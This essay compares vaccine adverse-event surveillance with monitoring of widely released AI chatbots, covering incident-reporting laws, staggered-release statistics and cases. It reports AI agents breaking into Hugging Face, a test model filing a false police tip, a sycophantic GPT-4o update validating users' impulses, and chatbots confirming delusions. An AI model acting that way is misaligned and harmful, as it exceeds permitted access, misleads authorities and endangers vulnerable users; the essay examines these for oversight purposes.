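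| Clotting, Janssen | Day 17, 2 to 3 million doses | Day 42, about 6.9 million doses | 1.4 million doses (women aged 20 to 50) | Pause, then a warning on day 52 |
| Myocarditis, mRNA vaccines | Day 76, about 73 million doses | Day 165, about 290 million doses | About 9 million second doses (males aged 12 to 29) | Clinical guidance, then a warning on day 193 |

Several of these figures are estimates. The RotaShield figures start from the 1.5 million doses that CDC used in its July 1999 calculation and assume that clinics kept vaccinating at the same average pace. Experts later thought the true total might have been closer to one million. Some anaphylaxis precautions were in place from the start of the campaign because Britain had already reported cases. Day 23 is when the agencies published the first 21 American cases. The myocarditis totals include every COVID-19 vaccine.

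### Why the national total misleads

The number of COVID-19 vaccine doses grew quickly in the spring of 2021. CDC's *Safer Communities Mean Safer Schools* (2021), a weekly bulletin, recorded 68.3 million doses by 25 February, and its *COVID Data Tracker Weekly Review* (2021) recorded 237.4 million by 29 April. Later issues recorded 266.6 million on 13 May and 320.7 million on 24 June.

| Date in 2021 | All COVID-19 doses (millions) | Second mRNA doses (millions) | Second mRNA doses to males aged 12 to 29 (millions) |
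|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 68.3 | 21.6 | at most 1.6 |
| 29 April | 237.4 | about 92 | at most 7 |
| 13 May | 266.6 | about 110 | at most 8 |
| 11 June | about 307 | 132.5 | 10.0 |
| 24 June | 320.7 | about 139 | 11 to 12 |

Only the 11 June figure for young men, from Shimabukuro's ACIP slides, is a direct count. The limits for earlier dates assume that young men had received the same share of second doses as in June, 7.6%. Their real share was probably smaller, because most became eligible late. The official counts are also imprecise. Shimabukuro told an FDA committee that people aged 18 to 24 had received 9.8 million second doses by 31 May, but the ACIP slides listed 9.6 million by 11 June.

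By 11 June, clinics had given about 296 million mRNA doses, according to Gargano and colleagues. This total overstated the most informative exposure, the 10 million second doses given to young men, by a factor of about 30. In late February, the factor was at least 40.

The other doses also made the harm harder to see. People aged 50 and over had received 56% of second doses, and VAERS had 57 reports of heart inflammation in the week after those doses. That was no clear excess, because Shimabukuro's expected range for the group adds up to between 14 and 144 cases. Among males aged 12 to 29, there were 406 reports, 21 times the most expected (19). Across all ages and both sexes, there were 636 reports, 2.6 times the most expected (245).

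Much less exposure was enough to detect the harm in a high-risk group. The military doctors found more myocarditis than expected after 436,000 second doses to male service members, less than 0.2% of the national total at the end of April. The VSD had almost no data on second doses in the youngest recipients when it might have helped. By 29 May, its health plans had given 110,826 first doses to children aged 12 to 15 but only 121 second doses.

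### How many cases the vaccines had caused

Multiplying the exposure by the risk gives a rough count of the cases that the doses already given would cause, including cases in people who had not yet fallen ill when officials acted.

| Harm | Exposure by first action | Assumed risk | Estimated cases caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intussusception | 0.5 to 1 million infants | 1 in 10,000 infants | 50 to 100 |
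| Anaphylaxis | About 5 million doses | 5 to 11 per million doses | 25 to 55 |
| Clotting after Janssen | About 8 million doses | 3.5 to 3.8 per million doses | About 30 |
| Myocarditis in males aged 12 to 29 | About 9 million second doses | 40 to 80 per million second doses | 360 to 720 |

The number of infants given RotaShield is uncertain. The lower figure is based on an estimate that 13% of American infants received the vaccine. The higher figure, about 1 million, is 1.7 million doses divided by 1.7, the average number of doses per vaccinated infant at Kaiser.

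Two other estimates can be used to check the result. In the week after a dose, the rates at Kaiser and in Minnesota exceeded the background rate by about 240 to 270 cases per 100,000 infant-years. For 1.5 million doses, that means about 70 to 77 extra cases by 1 June, which CDC could have calculated in July 1999. The later VAERS data give a somewhat higher estimate. Reviewers confirmed 60 cases within a week of vaccination, and if VAERS had captured 47% of all cases, the true number was about 128. Subtracting the 7 to 16 expected by chance leaves 112 to 121.

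For Janssen, the exposure is 8 million doses rather than 6.9 million because many doses given before the pause entered the records late. The estimate of 30 cases is close to the 28 that CDC had confirmed by early May among people vaccinated before the pause. Officials knew of six cases when they called the pause.

The lower myocarditis risk is the June 2021 VAERS reporting rate. The higher one allows for under-reporting, because the VSD later found a rate more than twice as high among boys aged 12 to 17. The estimate rises to between 460 and 920 cases by the formal warning on 25 June. It leaves out women, older men and cases after a first dose. Among people aged 12 to 29, second doses in males accounted for about three-quarters of the reports in the week after vaccination, so the full number was probably about a third higher.

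These counts do not measure how severe the harms were. Most of the myocarditis patients recovered quickly, while three of the first 28 clotting patients had died by early May.

### Which delay took longest

The time before regulators acted had five stages: exposure, illness, reporting, analysis and the decision itself. The slowest stage differed between episodes.

For RotaShield, the main delay was in reporting. The earliest of the 15 infants in CDC's July report fell ill on 21 November 1998, day 82. VAERS received no report of intussusception until day 109, so that infant's case took at least 27 days to arrive. CDC began its investigation on day 269, after nine reports. Infants were being vaccinated throughout those months, but in early July VAERS still held at most a fifth of the cases. With complete reporting, it would have received nine much earlier. The investigation and the decision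 together took another 49 days.

The response to anaphylaxis had almost no delay at any step. VaST was discussing cases by day 7. According to Lee and Hopkins's timeline, ACIP did not hear VaST's assessment until 27 January, day 44, but clinics already had their instructions by then.

For the Janssen clots, most of the 42 days passed while people were being vaccinated and falling ill. At about 3.5 cases per million doses, two million doses would cause seven cases, and the first six patients fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination. VAERS received its first report on day 17 and had six by day 41, and officials made their decision a day later.

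The delay in detecting myocarditis is harder to break down by cause. In the first ten weeks, the main obstacle was that few young Americans had received a second dose. Israel's inquiry on day 76 could have made up for much of the missing American evidence, but VaST did not see an excess in VAERS until day 161, 85 days later. By late February, even 300,000 second doses to young men would have caused about 12 cases, when fewer than one would be expected without vaccination. An excess that large should have stood out if doctors had reported the cases and analysts had separated them by age, sex and dose.

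Some evidence suggests that reports of heart inflammation were slow to reach VAERS, but the counts are hard to compare. A search on 23 February found 27 reports. A timeline from Sen. Ron Johnson's office, which relies on press accounts, lists 28 for January and 64 for February. Late reports, different search terms or different ways of dating cases could each explain part of the gap.

CDC published advice within four days of VaST seeing the excess. Its public page, *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination* (2021), is dated 27 May, and guidance for clinicians followed the next day. FDA's warning came another four weeks later. Reporting and comparison therefore took longer than the final decision.

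### What a delay costs in a fast rollout

Vaccination continues while officials investigate, so a faster programme gives more doses during the same delay. Suppose a harm becomes visible after two million doses, and officials then take seven weeks to respond. At RotaShield's average pace of about 5,500 doses a day, reaching two million would take a year, and the delay would add 270,000 doses. In late April 2021, American clinics were giving 2.6 million COVID-19 doses a day. At that pace, reaching two million would take less than a day, and the delay would add 127 million. If the harm follows one dose in 100,000, the delay would lead to about three more cases at RotaShield's pace and nearly 1,300 more at the 2021 pace.

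Investigators therefore need to work faster when a vaccine is rolled out faster, and the rate that matters is the one in the group at risk. The national rate had already fallen to 2.1 million doses a day by mid-May, but vaccination of children aged 12 to 15 had only just begun. They had received 3.26 million doses by 31 May and about 6 million by 11 June, an average of roughly 250,000 a day between those dates.

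Slowing the whole campaign to give analysts more time would have been a poor remedy in early 2021, because about 2,000 Americans a day were still dying of COVID-19 in late February. By late June, fewer than 300 a day were dying, so a delay would have put fewer lives at risk by the time most young men were eligible.

Stopping one vaccine sets back a vaccination campaign much less when others remain available. The US had administered 205.9 million doses as of 17 April, four days into the Janssen pause (Reuters, *US administers 205.9 million doses of Covid-19 vaccines*), and 228.7 million by 25 April (GDN Online). Clinics therefore recorded an average of almost 2.9 million doses a day while giving hardly any Janssen vaccine.

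The order in which people are vaccinated also affects how much exposure builds up. If clinics had vaccinated a few hundred thousand young volunteers early and followed them closely, the harm might have appeared before millions of others were vaccinated. But in the winter of 2021, those doses would have been taken from people who needed them more.

### Ixchiq and the RSV vaccines

Regulators acted on Ixchiq after far less exposure. Ixchiq is a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain. FDA licensed it in November 2023 after trials with about 3,500 recipients, fewer than 400 of them 65 or older. By the rule of three, a group of 400 is too small to rule out a risk of about 1 in 130.

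On 9 May 2025, CDC and FDA recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. The manufacturer, Valneva, had distributed about 80,000 doses worldwide, and there were reports of 17 serious adverse events in people aged 62 to 89, two of them fatal, or about one report for every 4,700 doses. The rate among older recipients must have been higher, since they received only some of the doses.

The vaccine may not have caused all 17 events, but several resembled chikungunya, which made coincidence less likely. Laboratory tests found the vaccine strain of the virus in one fatal case of brain inflammation. The FDA ended the pause in early August and tightened the label, then suspended the US licence on 22 August after further serious cases. Eighty thousand doses were enough to reveal the harm because the risk was high and the illness was distinctive.

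FDA took much longer to require a warning for the vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe lung infection in old age. It licensed GSK's Arexvy and Pfizer's Abrysvo in May 2023 for people aged 60 and over. Officials watched for Guillain-Barré syndrome from the start because a few trial participants had developed it. FDA required a warning about the syndrome on 7 January 2025, about 17 months after clinics began vaccinating.

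FDA's study of Medicare records estimated 7 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million doses of Arexvy and 9 per million doses of Abrysvo. At least ten million people had received one of the vaccines by then, so the vaccines had probably caused at least 70 to 90 cases. The confidence interval for Abrysvo included no increase. When a harm is this rare and also occurs naturally in the vaccinated group, it may be unclear even after millions of doses whether a vaccine causes it.

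The difference in exposure fits the difference in risk. Ixchiq's reported rate of serious events was more than 20 times the estimated risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after either RSV vaccine. The benefits also differed, because RSV hospitalizes at least 60,000 older Americans each year, while chikungunya rarely spreads in the mainland United States and most American recipients of Ixchiq were travellers.

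### Would an earlier signal have changed the decision?

An earlier signal is useful only if it is strong enough for the decision officials have to make. Clinical guidance needs the least evidence, because a false alarm takes up only a little of doctors' time and leads to unnecessary tests for some patients. A warning on the label needs reasonable evidence that the vaccine caused the harm. Before withdrawing a vaccine, officials also need to know how large the risk is, what the vaccine prevents and what people could use instead. A pause needs more evidence than a warning but less than a withdrawal, because officials can reverse it.

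CDC issued its myocarditis guidance in May 2021, before VaST had called the link likely. A later version, *Clinical Considerations*, states that evidence from several monitoring systems supports a causal association.

For RotaShield, an earlier signal would probably have brought an earlier pause, unless the signal had come during the winter rotavirus season. In the VSD replay, the alarm came on 1 May, and a pause that day would have prevented about 20 to 25 cases of intussusception. Withdrawal would still have had to wait for CDC's larger studies. It came three months after the pause, once those studies had begun to produce results.

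Regulators could have gained less time with the Janssen vaccine. Pausing it two weeks earlier would have prevented perhaps eight cases, but officials would have had to act on only a few reports. An earlier alert about treatment is easier to defend, because doctors gave heparin to most of the patients admitted before CDC's alert. Warning them against it would have made sense even if the vaccine had turned out to be harmless.

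An earlier myocarditis signal would almost certainly not have led to withdrawal, because COVID-19 was killing more people in the spring than in June, when ACIP kept its recommendation. But a warning a few weeks earlier would have made a large difference to the families of young teenagers. Boys and girls aged 12 to 15 had received only 134,041 second doses by 31 May, so a warning in mid-May would have come before nearly all of that age group's second doses. By 11 June, boys aged 12 to 17 had received two million second doses, and VAERS had 128 reports of heart inflammation in the week after those doses.

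## Do broad AI releases have what this kind of monitoring needs?

Weekly vaccine monitoring needs a count of the people exposed, a record of what each person received and when, independent records of illness, a background rate, a comparison group, and someone with the authority to act. AI developers can keep better exposure records than most vaccine programmes have had, but AI has no counterpart to the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), which links vaccinations to later health outcomes. Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but they would not cover most rare harms of the kind found after vaccination.

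### Who used which model, and when

When someone uses a chatbot through an account, the developer can log the time, the account and the model used, so it can count each model's daily users. For RotaShield, CDC had only the manufacturer's rough estimate of the doses given.

The logs still have gaps. One person may hold several accounts, and a family may share one. If another company builds a product on the model, the developer sees that company's traffic but may not know who the users are. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, there may be no central log. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the monitoring of AI health products between developers, who track performance, and the organizations that adopt the products, which check safety in practice. It warns that data silos may limit this work.

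A model's name also doesn't fully identify what users were exposed to, because a developer can change the hidden instructions, safety filters or tools without renaming the model. Developers often replace models too. If a model is in use for two months and its harm takes three months to appear, users will already be on its successor by then.

AI use has no single date of exposure either. Analysts count a vaccine's risk interval from the day of the injection, but a person may use a chatbot for hours every day for a year. The harm might depend on the total time or on one bad conversation. Analysts could count from a person's first day on a new model, but many users will have used a similar model the day before.

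The injured person may also never have used the product. If a criminal uses AI to defraud someone, the developer has records of the criminal's use and the bank has a record of the victim's loss, but nothing links them.

### What happened to the users afterwards

The biggest gap is in data on outcomes. The developer holds the usage logs, while hospitals, police forces and banks hold the records of harm. No developer is publicly known to link the two sets of records routinely.

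The VSD eased privacy concerns by sending only counts to its coordinating centre. That would not be enough for AI, because somebody would first have to match individual users to patients. An independent body could do the matching without the conversations, using only the dates of use and the model version. Many people would still object to anyone connecting their chatbot account to their medical record. Asking for volunteers would answer that objection but leave a smaller group, which might differ from other users.

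Conversations are a faster source of evidence than hospital bills. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarize and group conversations so that staff can study patterns without reading each one. A developer could use a similar tool to look every day for signs of self-harm or psychosis. The tool might also find problems that nobody had listed in advance.

The product affects what users talk about. A model that encourages people to discuss their feelings will produce more conversations about distress even if nobody is more distressed. A user who goes into hospital may stop using the product. False positives are also a problem. If 1 in 100,000 users has a condition and the software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 users without it, it will produce about 100 false cases for every real one.

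### Background rates and comparison groups

Hospital statistics give a background rate for many illnesses, but AI users may differ from the general population in age, health and other ways. For some harms, such as adopting a false belief and acting on it, nobody keeps reliable figures. Comparing users before and after a release can also mislead. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* points out that people change their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model, so a change in outcomes may be due to changes in the users.

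A developer that moves everyone to a new model within a few days also loses its best comparison group. The VSD had a similar problem with the Janssen vaccine.

But developers can solve this problem more easily than health officials could. In early 2021 officials had good reason to vaccinate older people first, so early and late recipients differed greatly. A developer can choose at random which users get a new model first, and software companies already test many features this way. The developer can also end the exposure within hours by restoring the old model, whereas nobody can take back a vaccine dose. A rollback does not reverse harm already done or affect copies people have downloaded.

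### Incident databases and reporting laws

The closest public counterparts to VAERS are collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the press. They share the main weakness of VAERS, which is that they count reports but not the number of people exposed. A harm also usually has to become news before they record it, so a man who quietly loses his savings after bad advice from a chatbot is unlikely to appear in them.

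Governments have begun to require AI developers to report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union required this for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start date |
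|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most urgent cases | Main high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
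| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 probably has little to apply to until the rules on high-risk AI systems take effect. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists no separate date for Article 73. But the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Article 55, which covers the most capable models and has applied for over a year, matters more for broad releases because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk.

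The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 73* text, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

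This wording poorly suits rare harms that are visible only in statistics. No doctor could have said whether RotaShield had caused a particular infant's bowel obstruction, and the link emerged only from data on many infants. An AI provider that looked honestly at one user's breakdown might likewise conclude that its system was unlikely to be the cause, and reach the same conclusion about the next 50, even if the system had contributed to some of them.

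California's SB 53 is narrower. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, however many or few people use them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that define it) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon;
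- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose a chatbot seriously injured 1 in 100,000 of its 100 million users. Those 1,000 people would be harmed in separate conversations, so their injuries would not count as a single incident, and the developer would probably have nothing to report.

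The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, attracted worldwide attention. California officials decided that it did not meet the threshold either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require reports of similar incidents in future.

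Outside researchers will see little of what developers file in California. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and that the versions sent to the governor and legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. New York's reports are also exempt from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026). From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year, but researchers could not use it to look for patterns that officials have missed, as they can with downloadable VAERS data.

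### Who could order a release to stop?

Europe has officials with this authority. Once a national authority receives a report under Article 73, it has seven days to take appropriate measures. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists withdrawal and restrictions on distribution among the possible measures. It also lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to report. The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to Orrick, the office will receive serious incident reports from those companies, and the amendments clarify its inspection powers.

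The United States has no equivalent of the FDA for AI. In September 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a new White House task force said the next month that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and chose an official to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. California's SB 53 provides for civil penalties but does not let the state withdraw a model. In practice, the company that profits from an American release usually decides whether to pause it.

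### Proposals that borrow from drug and vaccine safety

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cited in SB 53, recommended adverse event reporting for AI and named VAERS among its precedents. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) used myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination to show what such reporting can achieve. The example gives such reporting too much credit, because Israeli officials and US military doctors noticed the problem before VAERS showed an excess. The military doctors could count both doses and cases in one known population, an ability that AI monitoring lacks.

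Other proposals differ on who should report. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) would let members of the public report problems with a particular system and then look for patterns in the combined reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats drug safety reporting as the right model for monitoring what deployed AI systems can do, and stresses that a regulator can run the reporting itself. That would help if a company had reason to hide a problem, but not if no user or doctor connected the harm to AI. The connection is hard to make when the harm is a vague illness that appears weeks after many conversations.

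*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's policy brief for the research organization GovAI, offers the most detailed criticism of the current laws. It recommends that developers also report near misses and incidents during training and internal use, that independent investigators examine the serious ones, and that the rules specify which data developers must preserve. Preserved data would matter a great deal for rare harms, because analysts could check old usage logs once someone suspected a problem, as researchers did with RotaShield's records.

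Some critics say all these schemes define harm too vaguely. DLA Piper notes that the AI Act has been broadly criticized by industry for leaving terms undefined. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects that the Commission's draft guidance assumes a single failure with a simple cause, and so misses harms that build up as AI systems interact. Regulators cannot easily satisfy both complaints, because a definition precise enough for a company's lawyers will tend to leave out harms that nobody has yet described. Vaccine officials avoided much of this problem by accepting every report and defining cases afterwards.

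Weak incentives to report are a more serious problem. A doctor who reports to VAERS is usually describing someone else's product, while an AI developer is reporting on its own and may face fines, or lawsuits from affected users. The Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and GovAI suggests legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Reports from outsiders would be a useful check. SB 53 lets the public file them, but the state, which must review developers' reports, may ignore the public's.

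*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. That is a fair reason to start with a limited law. But evidence about the most extreme incidents will show little about ordinary use, so a developer or regulator who wants to find rare harms there will need to look for them deliberately.

### A staggered release, worked through

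Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model makes users more likely to enter hospital with a first episode of psychosis. Assume that 1 in every 100,000 users would do so in any given month with the old model. (The figure is invented.) The test would work like this:

1. The developer publishes the outcome, the period and the statistical test in advance.
2. It splits users at random. Half get the new model now, and half keep the old one for a month.
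3. An independent body matches both groups to hospital records and confirms the cases without knowing who had which model.
4. It compares the two counts.

If p₀ is the monthly risk with the old model and p₁ the risk with the new one, the number of users needed is roughly:

users per group = 7.84 × (p₀ + p₁) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a conventional 5% test. To detect a doubling, from 1 to 2 in 100,000:

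7.84 × 0.00003 ÷ 0.00001² ≈ 2.35 million

The test therefore needs about 4.7 million users in total. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Effect of the new model | Users needed per group | Cases expected with old model | Cases expected with new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% increase | 43 million | 431 | 517 |
| 50% increase | 7.8 million | 78 | 118 |
| Doubling | 2.4 million | 24 | 47 |
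| Tenfold increase | 0.11 million | 1 | 11 |

The largest chatbots have enough users to detect a doubling, but these figures assume that investigators can see every hospital admission. If they could see records for only 3.5% of users, which is the VSD's share of the US population, the test would need about 134 million people. If the invented risk were 1 in 100,000 per year instead of per month, a one-month test with complete records would need 56 million people.

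Users who ignore the new model also weaken the test. If only half of the first group tried it, the doubling would shrink to a 50% increase across the group, and the test would need more than three times as many people. Checking the results every week, with a threshold adjusted for four checks, would increase the number of people needed by about a fifth.

If the new model doubled the risk, it would put about 24 people in the first group in hospital during the month. That is close to the number of clotting cases the Janssen vaccine had caused by the time of the pause. Releasing the same model to 100 million people at once would cause about 1,000 cases in a month and leave no comparison group.

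Some users would object to being part of an experiment, but they would have at least as much reason to object to an ordinary release, which exposes more people and produces less evidence. A developer would also not want to hold back a better model while its rivals released theirs. That objection is harder to answer, though a month's delay for half the users is a modest sacrifice.

A month is also too short to detect some harms, and hospital records can take several months to arrive, as they did in Yih's study. A developer that gave everyone the new model after one month would probably not yet have a reliable answer. It could still compare the first month's admissions once the records arrived, if it had kept a list of who was in each group.

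## How quickly have harms from widely released AI systems been caught?

In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing a flattering version of ChatGPT three days after finishing its release. Delusions and suicides linked to chatbots took years to attract serious attention, and researchers still don't know how many of them the chatbots caused. The flattery was caught faster largely because it appeared in ordinary conversations all over the world, whereas breakdowns are rare, happen away from the screen and also affect people who have never used a chatbot.

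| Case | Start | First outside report | Developer's recognition | Action | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Within about three days | 27 April 2025 | Rollback from 28 April | Up to 500 million weekly users |
| Delusions and suicides linked to ChatGPT | GPT-4o released in May 2024 | Press reports by June 2025 | First estimates on 27 October 2025 | Retrained default model, October 2025 | More than 800 million weekly users |
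| False police tip by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July 2026 | None | 28 September 2026 | No live web access in internal evaluations | One police website |

The false tip came from Anthropic's own testing rather than a public release, but it gives an idea of how long a developer can take to notice what its model has done.

### The GPT-4o update

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

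The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained the model had become fawning. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff agreed that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

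Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users, whose ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. Users' approval was the wrong thing to measure, because people often enjoy flattery. The same problem had probably affected training, where OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

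Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI relied on the user trial and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. After a similarly weak hint in the RotaShield trials, officials at least put bowel obstruction on the list of things to watch for. OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests only after the rollback.

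OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That is an upper limit on the number exposed, since not all of them would have used this model during those few days. Even so, exposure was very fast by medical standards. American clinics took more than six months to give 321 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine.

The rollback was fast, but it is weak evidence of how quickly rare harms would be caught. Sycophancy was more like a sore arm than like myocarditis, because it was common and immediate, and anyone could check for it by opening the app. Another blatant fault was just as easy to spot the following month, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed within a day.

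OpenAI also withdrew the update because of how it behaved, and nobody has established whether it made anyone ill. The company replaced it with an earlier version of GPT-4o, which it described as more balanced but which may still have been sycophantic enough to harm a few people without prompting widespread complaints.

### Deaths and delusions

Isolated warnings had been public for some time. In 2023 a British court heard that Replika, a companion chatbot, had influenced a man who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The judge found that he was psychotic but criminally responsible. A single case in a man who was already ill was not enough to establish a pattern.

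The deaths of two American teenagers drew much more attention. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) identifies them as Sewell Setzer III, 14, who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and Adam Raine, 16, who used ChatGPT. Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), her suit alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicide in a final exchange. Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denies responsibility.

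Most of the public therefore learned of the first death about eight months after it happened, and of the second more than four months after. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update, so the quick rollback could not have helped him. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued.

Lawsuits can bring out evidence that no voluntary report would contain, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. But they move slowly, and a court decides whether a company is liable for a particular death, not how often such deaths occur. Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no jury decided what part the chatbot played.

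The first figures for a whole user population came from the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated the percentage of users whose conversations showed possible signs of trouble in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

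| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved. False positives may also inflate the totals. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 users who had none of the symptoms in the top row, 400,000 of the 560,000 people counted there would be false positives.

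OpenAI had also retrained its default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that the new version gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory responses in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether fewer users were going into hospital, because it measures only the model's replies.

The largest collection of individual cases appeared in September 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through its website. About half came from the people affected and the rest from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Four reports described a suicide. Clinicians read each report and judged that 102 described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had apparently confirmed the false beliefs. The most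 common theme, in 47 reports, was a belief that the AI was conscious.

This is passive surveillance in its simplest form. Everyone included had come forward to report harm, nobody checked their accounts against medical records, and pairs of raters agreed only moderately on whether a person was deluded. ChatGPT featured in 68% of reports, which may just reflect its popularity. Morrin and colleagues call their results preliminary signal detection and say the results show neither how common the problem is nor whether chatbots cause it. They also note that when collection began, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, no surveillance data existed for these harms.

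In most of the 86 reports that gave a month, the harm began between April and September 2025. The researchers note that the sycophantic update came in April, as did a feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. But the update lasted only about five days, too short to explain a six-month cluster by itself. The survey also opened in August 2025, and the median length of symptoms was four months, so someone who had just had a typical illness and answered in the survey's first weeks would have dated the start to April regardless of what OpenAI had released.

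### Why cause is hard to establish

Psychiatrists do not yet agree on a name for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis", with the word "associated" because nobody has established a causal relationship.

The main difficulty is the background rate of suicide. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died at that rate, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide every week even if the product had no effect. Many of those people would have told the chatbot about their distress, as they might have told a friend or written in a diary. A despairing conversation found after a suicide is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

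Suppose chatbots raised the suicide rate among their users by 5%. That would mean 70 more deaths a week, far more than the Janssen vaccine caused in its whole American campaign. Nobody could detect the increase, because the background rate among users could easily be 5% higher or lower than the world average.

Individual cases also often have several possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* lists a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that a chatbot could help her "digitally resurrect" a dead sibling. She had just had a 36-hour sleep deficit and started taking stimulants again, either of which can bring on psychosis. Another case, a 41-year-old man, had a history of drug-induced psychosis, was taking hormones and was hardly sleeping.

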